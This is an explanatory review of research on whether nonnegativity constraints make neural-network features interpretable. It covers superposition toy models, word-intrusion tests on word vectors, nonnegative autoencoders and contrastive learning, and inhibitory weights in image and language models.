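To test this in nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues used images of 9 by 9 pixels with a single pixel lit. They divided each image into nine regions and trained a network with 25 hidden neurons to output two numbers from one to nine, one for "where" (which region contained the lit pixel) and one for "what" (its position within that region). Without nonnegativity and the energy penalties, the hidden neurons responded to combinations of the two, but with these constraints they divided into one group for "what" and another for "where".

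The researchers then changed which combinations appeared in training. Removing a single combination from one corner of the table of possibilities had no effect, but removing more of that corner made neurons mix the two answers. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle, did not cause mixing. Repeating some images to make the answers correlated caused less mixing than cutting a corner, even when the answers were equally informative about each other in both cases.

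The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) and in a model trained on realistic images. The image model is weaker evidence about sign constraints, because it limited each internal variable to ten possible values instead of forbidding negative ones.

Dorrell and colleagues also used the theory to explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment on rodents, rewards distorted this pattern, so the cells carried information about both location and reward. In another, the cells still represented only location. Rewards stayed in fixed places in the first experiment but sometimes appeared at random in the second, so only the second allowed every combination of location and reward. The researchers trained simulated networks on rooms with either kind of reward placement, and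 the networks kept separate neurons for location and reward unless every room had fixed rewards.

In another simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron tracked only one of them. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third were mixed. Similarly, an auditor who lacks the right concept could mistake a monosemantic neuron for a polysemantic one.

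The exact condition assumes perfect reconstruction, which real networks do not achieve. In one example, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, and one corner appeared only 1 per cent of the time. The network separated the two factors when the penalty on errors was strong, but with a weaker penalty it made errors on the rare corner and mixed the factors. Training data that contain every combination of factors may therefore not be enough to separate them, and rare combinations are often the ones an overseer cares about.

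*Convex Efficient Coding* extends the condition to layers that receive any linear mixture of the factors, including those where the columns of D are not perpendicular. If two factors push the input in similar directions, the penalty on weights can make the network mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. An auditor would therefore need to know how each factor affects the input as well as which combinations of factors occur.

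### More features than neurons

The theorems that require exact reconstruction all assume that the layer has at least as many neurons as factors. Superposition is the opposite case. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. With two features and one dimension, the weights can be W = (1, −1) and the bias zero, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose each feature has value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. If only the first is active, h is 1. The two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network recovers the input. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the network recovers the input too. If both are active, h is 0 and both outputs are 0. Elhage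 and colleagues found that networks learn such arrangements when features are rarely active, because two features are then rarely active together.

Nonnegative weights make this impossible. Both features can only raise h, and a nonnegative read-out can only rise with h. If the first feature raises h at least as much as the second, any output that responds to the second also responds to the first. Nonnegative weights rule out the form of superposition that adds the least error, in which interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

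But a ReLU with a negative bias, which a nonnegative-weight network is allowed to have, can also remove small amounts of positive interference. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features and five hidden neurons, using a ReLU on the hidden layer to keep its activations nonnegative. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network ignored the rest. When features were active 4 per cent of the time or less, the best of 1,000 trained networks represented each of the ten features with a different pair of neurons. Each neuron belonged to four of these pairs, so nonnegative activations had not made the neurons monosemantic.

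A short calculation shows that nonnegative weights do not guarantee it either. Arrange nine neurons in a 3-by-3 grid:

1 2 3

4 5 6

7 8 9

The three rows, the three columns, and the six diagonals, including those that wrap around the edges (159, 267, 348, 357, 168 and 249), are the twelve lines of an affine plane. Each line contains three neurons, and any two lines share at most one.

Each line stands for a feature that is either absent (0) or present (1). A present feature adds 1/√3 to each of its three neurons. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations of that feature's three neurons by 1/√3 and adds them. If only one feature is present, its total is 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the total for any other feature is 1/3 if the two lines cross and 0 if they don't. A bias of −1/3 followed by a ReLU leaves 2/3 for the present feature and 0 for the other eleven, and multiplying by 3/2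 restores the present feature's value to 1.

Nine neurons therefore store twelve features without negative weights, and without error as long as only one feature is present. Each neuron lies on four lines, so each is polysemantic. For instance, neuron 1 responds to features 123, 147, 159 and 168, which could be unrelated.

The code starts to fail when several features are present. If 123 and 456 are both present, the network correctly reads each as 1, but it also reads all three columns and all six diagonals as 1/2. If 123 and 147, which share a neuron, are both present, each gets a reading of 3/2 and six other features get 1/2. A higher threshold could still pick out the right two features in either case, but it can fail with three. The three rows together activate all nine neurons equally, and so do the three columns, so no later layer could distinguish which three features were present.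 The code also distorts features that vary in strength, because any feature with a value of 1/3 or less is read as 0.

Larger versions hold many more features. If n leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6, we can choose triples from n neurons so that every pair of neurons is in exactly one triple. This gives n(n − 1)/6 features with the same maximum overlap of 1/3, so the same bias works. A version with 99 neurons would hold 1,617 features, and each neuron would respond to 49 of them.

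Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. The models then made larger errors because they no longer represented the less important features.

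## Do people find nonnegative features easier to read?

A code without negative numbers can still pack several unrelated features into each neuron, but people might find nonnegative features easier to read. Researchers have tested this with human judges mainly on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Popular programs such as GloVe and word2vec learn these lists from a large collection of text and give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. A typical list has 300 numbers, and each position in it is called a dimension. In ordinary word vectors, a single dimension rarely has an obvious meaning.

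### The word intrusion test

To test whether a dimension means anything to people, an experimenter ranks all the words by their value in that dimension and takes the top five, which might be "violin", "flute", "cello", "trumpet" and "clarinet". The experimenter then adds an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking, such as "mortgage". The intruder must also be in the top tenth of some other dimension, so that it is not a word with low values everywhere. Judges see the six words in random order and pick the one that does not belong.

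Almost anyone would pick "mortgage" as the intruder. But if the top five words were "well", "long", "if", "year" and "watch", judges could only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The score for a set of word vectors is the percentage of its dimensions for which judges find the intruder.

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls this the de facto evaluation of interpretability. But *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that human judges are expensive and that the test gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension.

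### Scores for word vectors

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, compared two ways of factorizing a table of word statistics from billions of words of web text: singular value decomposition (SVD), which has no sign constraints, and their own method, NNSE. Like NMF, NNSE requires the amounts to be nonnegative, but it allows negative numbers in the parts. It also penalizes the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. With 300 dimensions, a word had nonzero amounts for only 29 of them on average.

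Three paid workers judged each dimension, and the majority answer counted. With 300 dimensions, they found the intruder in 92 per cent of cases for NNSE and 46 per cent for SVD. The scores were 72 and 44 per cent with 50 dimensions, and 86 and 28 per cent with 1,000. But NNSE, the more readable model, needed at least 1,000 dimensions to do well on tests of word meaning, while SVD did best with 200 to 300.

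In *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015) added nonnegativity to skip-gram, a word2vec method that trains vectors to predict a word's neighbours. Their simpler version resets negative numbers to zero after each update. A gentler version first shrinks the update, usually until it would push fewer than one in sixty of a word's numbers below zero. Human judges found the intruder 33 per cent of the time for ordinary skip-gram, 61 per cent for the simpler version and 95 per cent for the gentler one. The researchers do not report how many judges took part. Both versions obey the same constraint, yet they differ by 34 points, more than the 28 points between the simpler version and ordinary skip-gram.

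*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people find sparse word vectors easier to read, but the sparse vectors it tested contained negative numbers. They were at least ten times as long as the original vectors they were made from, and more than 90 per cent of their entries were zeros. Three judges each answered 100 questions about the original vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. Each question showed four words that scored highly on one dimension of the vectors, plus an intruder to pick out, so guessing would score 20 per cent. Average accuracy rose from 57 per cent with the original vectors to 71 per cent with the sparse ones, and all three judges improved. The researchers also made nonnegative vectors, as a step towards vectors of zeros and ones, but never showed them to the judges.

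SPINE (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) is a sparse autoencoder for word vectors. Its 1,000 hidden units have activations between 0 and 1, and penalties keep most of them near zero. For each set of vectors, three workers judged 300 dimensions, and the majority answer counted. SPINE scored 68 per cent with GloVe vectors as input and 75 per cent with word2vec vectors. The original vectors scored 23 and 26 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

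| Study | Score from guessing (%) | Ordinary vectors (%) | Constrained vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 17 | SVD: 46 | Sparse and nonnegative: 92 |
| Luo and colleagues | 17 | Skip-gram: 33 | Nonnegative: 61 or 95, depending on the update |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 20 | Average of four kinds: 57 | Sparse, with negative numbers: 71 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 20 | GloVe: 23; word2vec: 26 | Sparse and nonnegative (SPINE): 68; 75 |

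The rows are not directly comparable because Faruqui and colleagues averaged the judges' individual scores, whereas a majority vote hides some individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 71 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them are right about 80 per cent of the time.

### Signs, zeros and axes

All the nonnegative vectors in the table scored higher than the ordinary skip-gram vectors, but those were a weak baseline. Skip-gram vectors can be rotated freely, like the factors of an unconstrained factorization, so a low score for their axes does not mean that negative numbers confuse people. Nonnegativity restricts these rotations, but so does a penalty that favours zeros.

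Judges in the study by Faruqui and colleagues did better with sparse vectors, even though these contained negative numbers. Sparsity alone may therefore bring some improvement, although the vectors were also much longer. Combining sparsity with nonnegativity does not guarantee a high score. Subramanian and colleagues also tested vectors made with Faruqui's method, which they describe as both sparse and nonnegative. These scored only 28 per cent when built from GloVe and 42 per cent when built from word2vec. The comparison gave SPINE an advantage, because Subramanian and colleagues had tuned it on an automatic measure of coherence but ran the older method with its recommended settings.

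Luo and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing nonnegativity alone, because it used no sparsity penalty. But nonnegativity can produce zeros even without a penalty. Skip-gram training lowers the dot product of unrelated words' vectors. If the vectors are nonnegative, the dot product cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when no dimension is nonzero for both words. Training therefore pushes unrelated words onto separate dimensions. Luo and colleagues do not report how many zeros their vectors contained.

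In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) directly compared sparse word vectors made with and without a nonnegativity constraint. They also rotated ordinary word vectors with a method that psychologists use to make questionnaire results easier to interpret. The method looks for axes on which each word has a few large values and many small ones. Their main rotations kept the axes perpendicular, which preserved the distances between words, and still allowed negative numbers.

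Human judges would have been impractical for so many versions, so Park and colleagues used an automatic score. They divided the average distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words. A higher ratio means a more coherent dimension.

| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse and nonnegative | 1.081 | 1.074 |
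| Best rotation | 1.596 | 1.289 |

Adding nonnegativity to sparsity slightly lowered one score and slightly raised the other, while rotation clearly improved both. This suggests that well-chosen axes matter more than avoiding negative numbers. However, the automatic score is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, because it is lower for sparse vectors than for the originals, while the judges in Faruqui and colleagues' study found sparse vectors easier to read.

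Some human evidence supports the same conclusion. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) used independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible and allows negative values. Three annotators found these axes more readable than word2vec's original ones, though usually in only one direction. Park and colleagues similarly found that when one end of a rotated axis was coherent, the other end tended not to be.

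This creates a problem for tests that use only the top end of each dimension. Suppose every dimension of a set of signed vectors has one perfectly readable end and one meaningless end, and the readable end is positive in only half the dimensions. Judges choosing among six words would find the intruder in that half and guess in the rest, scoring about 58 per cent. Reversing the signs of the other half would raise the score to 100 per cent without changing the information in the vectors.

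Murphy and colleagues showed workers only the top end of each SVD dimension, so the gap between 92 and 46 per cent may overstate the difference in readability. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because neither end has an obvious theme in the SVD dimension where "pear" had its largest value. The words at one end included "action", "records" and "government", and those at the other included "sound", "need" and "species".

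Nonnegativity helps readers by fixing in advance which end of an axis to look at. It is hard to tell from these studies whether it helps in any other way, because researchers have often assumed the benefit when designing their experiments. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues set out to test whether sparsity and nonnegativity make dimensions interpretable. But they made their sparse vectors nonnegative because earlier work had reported a benefit, so their results don't show the effect of nonnegativity alone.

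### Features learned from people's choices

Other studies used pictures of objects. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers three unlabelled photographs at a time and asked which object was least like the other two. They collected about 1.45 million choices covering 1,854 kinds of object.

Their model gives each object a list of nonnegative numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity S of two objects is the product of their values on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. The probability that people pair two of the three objects, leaving the third as the odd one out, is proportional to e^S. Suppose there are two dimensions, redness and food. A tomato has the values (1, 1), a lipstick (1, 0) and a glass of milk (0, 1.5). The similarities are 1 for tomato and lipstick, 1.5 for tomato and milk,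 and 0 for lipstick and milk. The model predicts that people will pair the tomato with the milk 55 per cent of the time and with the lipstick 33 per cent.

Training adjusts the numbers to fit the choices and penalizes the sum of the numbers. The resulting 49 dimensions predicted 64 per cent of new choices. Because people disagree, even a perfect model would have reached only about 67 per cent. The dimensions were also fairly stable. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training from other random starting points, an average of 39 dimensions matched closely between pairs of runs. They attribute this stability to the combination of nonnegativity and the penalty, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

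*Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) reports that people could name the dimensions, and that their labels were coherent and ranged from categories such as "building" to properties such as "flammable". *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that people could also accurately rate objects along the dimensions. Accurate rating is stronger evidence of understanding than finding an intruder, because a rater has to apply the concept to particular objects. But the dimensions summarize human judgements, so it is unsurprising that people understand them. Features that a network has learned for its own task might be much harder to name.

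### The same method on AI models

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied a similar method to VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They used its activations for 24,102 images to pick the odd one out in each of 20 million sets of three. Fitting sparse, nonnegative dimensions to these choices gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for human choices.

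Twelve people suggested labels for the network's dimensions, and many of the dimensions looked readable, with themes such as food, roundness or the colour green. But two raters who did not know which dimensions came from the network found its dimensions less interpretable overall than the human ones. More of the network's dimensions were visual, or mixed appearance with meaning.

Some of the labels were also misleading. One dimension appeared to represent animals, but it responded strongly to cages and mesh and only weakly to some animals. Heat maps of the relevant image regions and artificial images that maximized a dimension had generally seemed to confirm the labels. Mahner and colleagues found the discrepancies only by comparing the network's dimensions with matching human ones and looking at the images on which the two differed.

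Word intrusion could easily miss this kind of error. In the 300-dimension version of NNSE, each dimension was active for about 3,400 words on average, but the workers saw only five of them. A dimension whose top words are all animals would pass even if hundreds of lower-ranked words had nothing to do with animals.

Mahner and colleagues analysed activations that were already nonnegative because they came from ReLUs. But the 70 readable dimensions were a summary that the researchers fitted afterwards, not units of the network, and they captured 84 per cent of the variance in the similarities between images. An overseer who relied on them would be using a post hoc analysis in which nonnegativity is a property of the analyst's tool, and would miss part of the network's behaviour.

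In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues extended the approach to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a model that handles images as well as text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that each model's choices yielded 66 highly interpretable dimensions, with themes such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". These dimensions came from the models' answers about everyday objects, so they are not evidence that the models' internal units are readable. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which uses the human dimensions to train multimodal models, states that sparsity and nonnegativity ensure interpretability, but the misleading "animal" dimension in VGG-16 satisfied both constraints.

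### Tasks that judges never did

The judges in these studies spotted intruders, named dimensions, rated objects or rated how interpretable a dimension was. None had to predict when a model would make a mistake, find a planted fault, or say how switching off a feature would change a model's output. Those last three tasks are much closer to oversight, and someone could do well on word intrusion and still fail at all of them.

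Subramanian and colleagues argue that readable dimensions would help people explain predictions. A classifier that uses word vectors assigns a weight to each dimension, so a person could find the reasons for a prediction by looking up the dimensions with the largest positive and negative weights. The researchers trained such classifiers on SPINE vectors for tasks including sentiment analysis and news classification, and measured their accuracy, but did not ask anyone to explain a prediction.

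## What happens when deep networks are trained with nonnegativity constraints?

Most of the word vectors and object dimensions that people judged came from single-layer models. Researchers have also constrained either the weights or the features of deeper networks to be nonnegative, but they rarely asked other people to judge the results. In early experiments they inspected images of the weights themselves, and in later ones they mostly computed automatic scores.

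### Weights that look like pen strokes

In 2015 Jan Chorowski and Jacek Zurada trained a classifier with nonnegative weights and found features they could understand, such as characteristic parts of handwritten digits. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2015) notes that the constraint slightly reduced accuracy and that the method was hard to apply to networks with several layers. It also cites a nonnegative version of the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network that learns which patterns are probable. This version also described data as sums of parts.

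Their own network was an autoencoder trained with a penalty of (α/2)w² on each negative weight w, so training could leave a weight negative if that reduced the error enough. A second penalty kept each hidden unit's average activation near 0.05.

They trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and drew the incoming weights of each of its 196 hidden units as a small picture. The pictures showed strokes and dots that were more localized than those from NMF or an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The reconstruction error was 1.9, compared with 2.8 for NMF and 7.5 for the ordinary autoencoder.

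The constrained autoencoder's lower error may have little to do with avoiding negative weights. The ordinary autoencoder applied a penalty of the same strength to every weight, positive or negative. The constrained version removed that penalty from the positive weights, so it was less restricted than the ordinary one.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues then stacked several such layers, trained the whole network as a classifier, and reported that it was more accurate than similar networks built from other autoencoders. During this training, the penalty applied only to the output layer, so the hidden weights could become negative again. Pictures drawn before this training may therefore not describe the network that made the predictions.

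Ayinde and Zurada noticed that the penalty left many weights slightly below zero. As *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* explains, its pull on a negative weight is α|w|, which fades as the weight approaches zero. They added a penalty on |w| itself, whose pull is constant, but smoothed it for weights smaller than 0.1 to keep training stable. With their settings, the total pull on such a small weight is

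0.0003 × |w|/0.1 + 0.003|w| = 0.006|w|

This is twice as strong as the old pull, but it still fades to zero, so the method leaves fewer negative weights but doesn't guarantee that none remain. Ayinde and Zurada report only a very small loss of accuracy.

To show that the result was readable, Ayinde and Zurada built a small network for the digits 1, 2 and 6, with two hidden layers of ten units each, and followed an image of a 2 through it. Two units in the first layer responded most, each to a different part of the digit. They were strongly connected to four units in the second layer, which were strongly connected to the output for "2". The network gave that answer a probability of 99.6 per cent. A similar network for pictures of animals, human figures and aeroplanes mistook two animals for aeroplanes. Ayinde and Zurada attributed these errors to a lack of hidden units that had learned representative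 features of those animals.

Tracing a decision from input to output is more useful than finding that one unit looks like a pen stroke. But Ayinde and Zurada did not check their account by switching off the units. They also kept the first network small because a larger one might have been harder to interpret.

### One ReLU at the end of the network

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, constrained the features instead of the weights, and used much larger networks. They started from contrastive learning, a way of training a network on images without labels. The method makes altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training then adjusts the network so that two copies of the same photograph get similar features and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones. If f(x) is the list of features for image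 x, one version of the loss is

L = −2⟨f(x)·f(x₊)⟩ + ⟨(f(x)·f(x₋))²⟩

where x₊ is another copy of the same photograph, x₋ is a copy of a random photograph, the dots are dot products and the angle brackets denote averages.

This loss depends on the features only through their dot products, so rotating all the features together doesn't change it, as with skip-gram vectors. Wang and colleagues prove that the same is true of any loss that depends only on such similarities.

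Earlier work had shown that minimizing this loss is a form of matrix factorization. Imagine an enormous table A with a row and a column for every possible altered copy. The entry for copies x and x′ is

A(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / √(P(x)P(x′))

where P(x, x′) is the probability of drawing the two as a pair from the same photograph. Let F be a matrix whose row for x is √P(x) f(x). The squared error between A and FFᵀ has three terms when multiplied out. One does not depend on the features, and the other two are exactly the two terms of L.

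The entries of A are nonnegative because probabilities are. If we also require the features to be nonnegative, the problem becomes a symmetric version of NMF, in which the same matrix gives both the parts and the amounts. Wang and colleagues imposed this constraint by adding a ReLU to the network's final output, leaving all the weights free to take either sign.

Suppose there are two equally common classes of image, and the best features are (√2, 0) for one class and (0, √2) for the other. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1) without changing the dot products, which are 2 within a class and 0 between classes. The second feature is now active for every image, and only the sign of the first distinguishes the classes. A ReLU cannot output −1, so it rules out the rotated features.

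As in nonnegative skip-gram, the constraint also produces zeros, because training pushes dissimilar images onto separate features.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

An ordinary ReLU layer has nonnegative features too, but no guarantee that they are unique. Wang and colleagues do prove uniqueness, under some assumptions. Images belong to hidden classes, which can be finer than the usual labels (a type of car, for example), and the network has one feature for each class. The two copies in a pair are independent draws from the same hidden class. The best feature for class c is then

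f_c(x) = P(c | x) / √P(c)

which is the probability that the image belongs to the class, rescaled by how common the class is.

If every hidden class also has at least one image that belongs only to that class, this solution is unique up to the order of the features. Any other solution must be a rotation or reflection of this one, and these images rule out all of those except reorderings. Pixels that belong to only one part play a similar role in NMF.

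The independence assumption is hard to believe. Two crops of one photograph share lighting and background, unlike two random photographs of the same type of car. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that the hidden classes can be finer, down to one class per photograph. But the theorem also needs as many features as hidden classes, and a reader would learn very little from a feature that identifies a single photograph.

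Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which the assumption was easier to satisfy, forming each pair from two pictures with the same label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network mostly used ten features, as the theory predicts. They checked the other condition separately by counting how many features each CIFAR-10 image activated. The theorem requires images with only one active feature, but the sparsest images, 16 of them, had two. Wang and colleagues consider the condition approximately true.

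### Readable features and accurate features

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. With the ReLU, about 90 per cent of the features were zero for any given image, while ordinary contrastive features had almost no zeros. The images that activated a constrained feature most strongly usually belonged to one class, while those for an ordinary feature often came from several, such as deer and aeroplanes.

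Some features were dead, meaning they were inactive for every image. In one case, 86 of 512 were dead. A ReLU passes back no training signal when its input is negative, so a feature whose input is negative for every image tends to stay dead. Wang and colleagues tried letting some signal through for negative inputs while keeping the output nonnegative. This helped on CIFAR but did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

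They also compared the ReLU with a sparsity penalty on CIFAR-10, using the loss L. The ReLU made 70 per cent of the features zero, and the penalty only 0.03 per cent. But they counted a feature as zero only if its size was below 0.00001. A ReLU outputs exact zeros, while a penalty can shrink features without bringing them under such a strict threshold, so the comparison gives little evidence of how many features were negligible.

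A more useful result is that a nonnegativity constraint can reduce the number of features a reader has to consider. Wang and colleagues ranked 2,048 nonnegative features by average activation and kept the top quarter. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet-100 features kept its accuracy of 68.9 per cent with the top quarter, compared with 64.3 per cent for a random quarter. For ordinary features, the choice of quarter hardly mattered because the information was spread over all of them.

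Another score measured how much information about an image each feature provides that no other feature does. The constraint raised the average score of the best 100 features from 0.69 to 3.87, but the average over all features was almost the same with the constraint (0.48) as without it (0.47).

The constraint did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a linear classifier scored 69.4 per cent with it and 68.7 per cent without it, and training the whole network further on the labels gave 79.2 and 77.3 per cent. However, these figures come from an earlier, unconstrained layer, because contrastive learning normally discards the last few layers after training, and the added ReLU was in those layers. An auditor who studied the constrained features would be studying something the finished classifier does not contain.

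A developer could keep the constrained layer instead. On ImageNet-100 this would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point, since the classifier that directly used the constrained features scored 68.9 per cent. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with the loss L, where the constrained features scored 86.2 per cent and the earlier layer scored 88.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers with labels, requiring both the last layer's features and the weights applied to them to be nonnegative. Each class's score is then a sum of nonnegative terms. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1 to 78.6 per cent. The restriction on the final weights is mild, because the probabilities depend only on differences between the classes' scores.

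### Noisy labels and noisy images

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of features: ordinary contrastive features, nonnegative features, and features from a sparse autoencoder fitted to an ordinary network after training. They trained a linear classifier on each kind and made the task harder by mislabelling training images or altering test images. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100.

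| Test | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | Nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 60% of training labels wrong | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Sketches instead of photographs | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the nonnegative features were 1.8 points worse than ordinary ones with clean labels but 9.6 points better at the highest noise level. Learning is possible even when 90 per cent of the labels are wrong because the errors are spread over 99 classes, so the right label is still about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one.

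Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to each feature having one meaning. In their theoretical example, the task is to tell which of x₁ and x₂ is larger, and they compare a neuron that carries only x₁ with one that carries x₁ − x₂. The mixed neuron separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but the advantage disappears once a quarter of the labels are wrong.

A simpler explanation is that sparse features leave a classifier less room to memorize wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a tenth of the ImageNet-100 training images, the nonnegative version fitted those images less well (83.6 per cent compared with 88.5) but did better on new ones (52.9 compared with 49.2). Any good method of limiting memorization would have this effect, whether or not it made the features easier to understand. The gains are still a practical reason to use the constraint.

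### A feature for grass

The main measure of interpretability in this line of work is class consistency, which is the share of images activating a feature that belong to the most frequent class among them. The table shows the average over features, in per cent, from *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

| Data or network | Ordinary | Nonnegative | Nonnegative with gates |
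|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.0 | 14.9 | 36.1 |
| ResNet-50, a deeper network | 1.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 |

Ordinary features score exactly what guessing would give, 10 per cent with ten classes and 1 per cent with a hundred, because of how the measure works. An image counts as activating a feature if the activation's size exceeds 0.00001, and ordinary features are almost never that close to zero. Every image therefore counts for every feature, so with a hundred classes the score is 1 per cent whatever the feature represents. A feature with an activation of 10 for dogs and 0.001 for everything else would also score 1 per cent.

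The nonnegative scores are more informative, but they are low. On ImageNet-100, on average, about 85 per cent of the images that activate a feature come from outside its most frequent class. The score rose with the number of features, from 6.7 per cent with 256 to 17.6 per cent with 4,096.

Cui and colleagues blame a conflict in training. If a bird and an aeroplane both appear against a blue sky, the loss rewards a "sky" feature when it compares two copies of the bird photograph and penalizes the same feature when it compares the bird with the aeroplane. They argue that this keeps the feature from settling. They add a small network that selects which features to switch off for each image. This roughly doubled consistency on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent.

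Some of their evidence supports this diagnosis. In the plain nonnegative network, features that were active on more images had less stable training signals. Computing each update from 4,096 images instead of 256 averages out some of this instability, and it raised the plain network's consistency on CIFAR-100 from 9.9 to 20.0 per cent, close to the 22 per cent achieved with the gates.

Their explanation of why the gates work is less convincing. A penalty draws each gate's probability of being open towards a target. They say this penalty discourages active features, but with the target of 0.8 used on CIFAR, it favours open gates. A gate that is always open incurs a penalty of log(1/0.8) = 0.22, while one that is always closed incurs log(1/0.2) = 1.61. Their proof leaves out the penalty for closed gates. Targets of 0.4 or less, which do favour closed gates, gave consistency scores between 5.7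 and 7.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, worse than using no gates.

The features they remove may not be faulty. Cui and colleagues found that the least class-specific features of the plain nonnegative network responded to background textures such as grass and water. A feature that responds only to grass is monosemantic, but it gets a low consistency score because grass appears behind many kinds of object.

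An overseer would want to see such a feature. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them may fail on a cow on a beach, and an active "grass" feature would be a warning. Cui and colleagues found that a classifier could still recognize backgrounds with 93.4 per cent accuracy after gating, about the same as before. This shows that the representation still contains the information, but not that a person could find it in a single feature.

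Class consistency is therefore a reasonable measure of how well features match a given list of labels, but a poor measure of understanding when the list leaves out the important concept.

### A language model with nonnegative features

In *Semi-Nonnegative GPT*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues imposed nonnegativity constraints on a language model during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The public abstract reports sparse, orthogonal representations and strong performance on later tasks. It doesn't give the model size, training data or loss, so readers can't tell from the abstract how much the constraint hurt performance.

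Nonnegative features may also suit language less well than they suit photographs. *AbsTopK* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders, points out that a nonnegative feature cannot represent both ends of a concept such as male versus female, so the model needs a separate feature for each end. Each feature may be easy to name, but a reader has to notice that the two belong together.

Sparsity and orthogonality are weak evidence that each feature has a single meaning. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard training objectives for sparse autoencoders only weakly encourage single-concept features, and proposes rewarding such features directly.

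A code can be nonnegative, very sparse and almost orthogonal even when every neuron has many meanings. In the 99-neuron code that stores 1,617 features in overlapping triples, each neuron represents 49 features. When one feature is present, only three neurons are active, so 97 per cent of the activations are zero. Any two neurons share one feature, so if all features are equally common, the overlap between the neurons' activations is 1/49, or about 2 per cent.

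## What do ordinary networks use negative weights for?

Networks trained without a sign constraint end up with many negative weights. Anyone who wants to ban or rearrange those weights needs to know what they do.

### Detectors that inhibit each other

Some of the clearest examples come from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues traced individual connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its curve detectors have positive weights from earlier detectors of similar curves and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the opposite way. The network also detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. Over several layers, the detectors for each direction inhibit those for the other, and the network then combines them into units that respond to dog heads facing either way.

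Language models also suppress particular words. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues described an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" because it has just appeared. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the last layers of GPT-2 models, that lower the probability of a group of related words.

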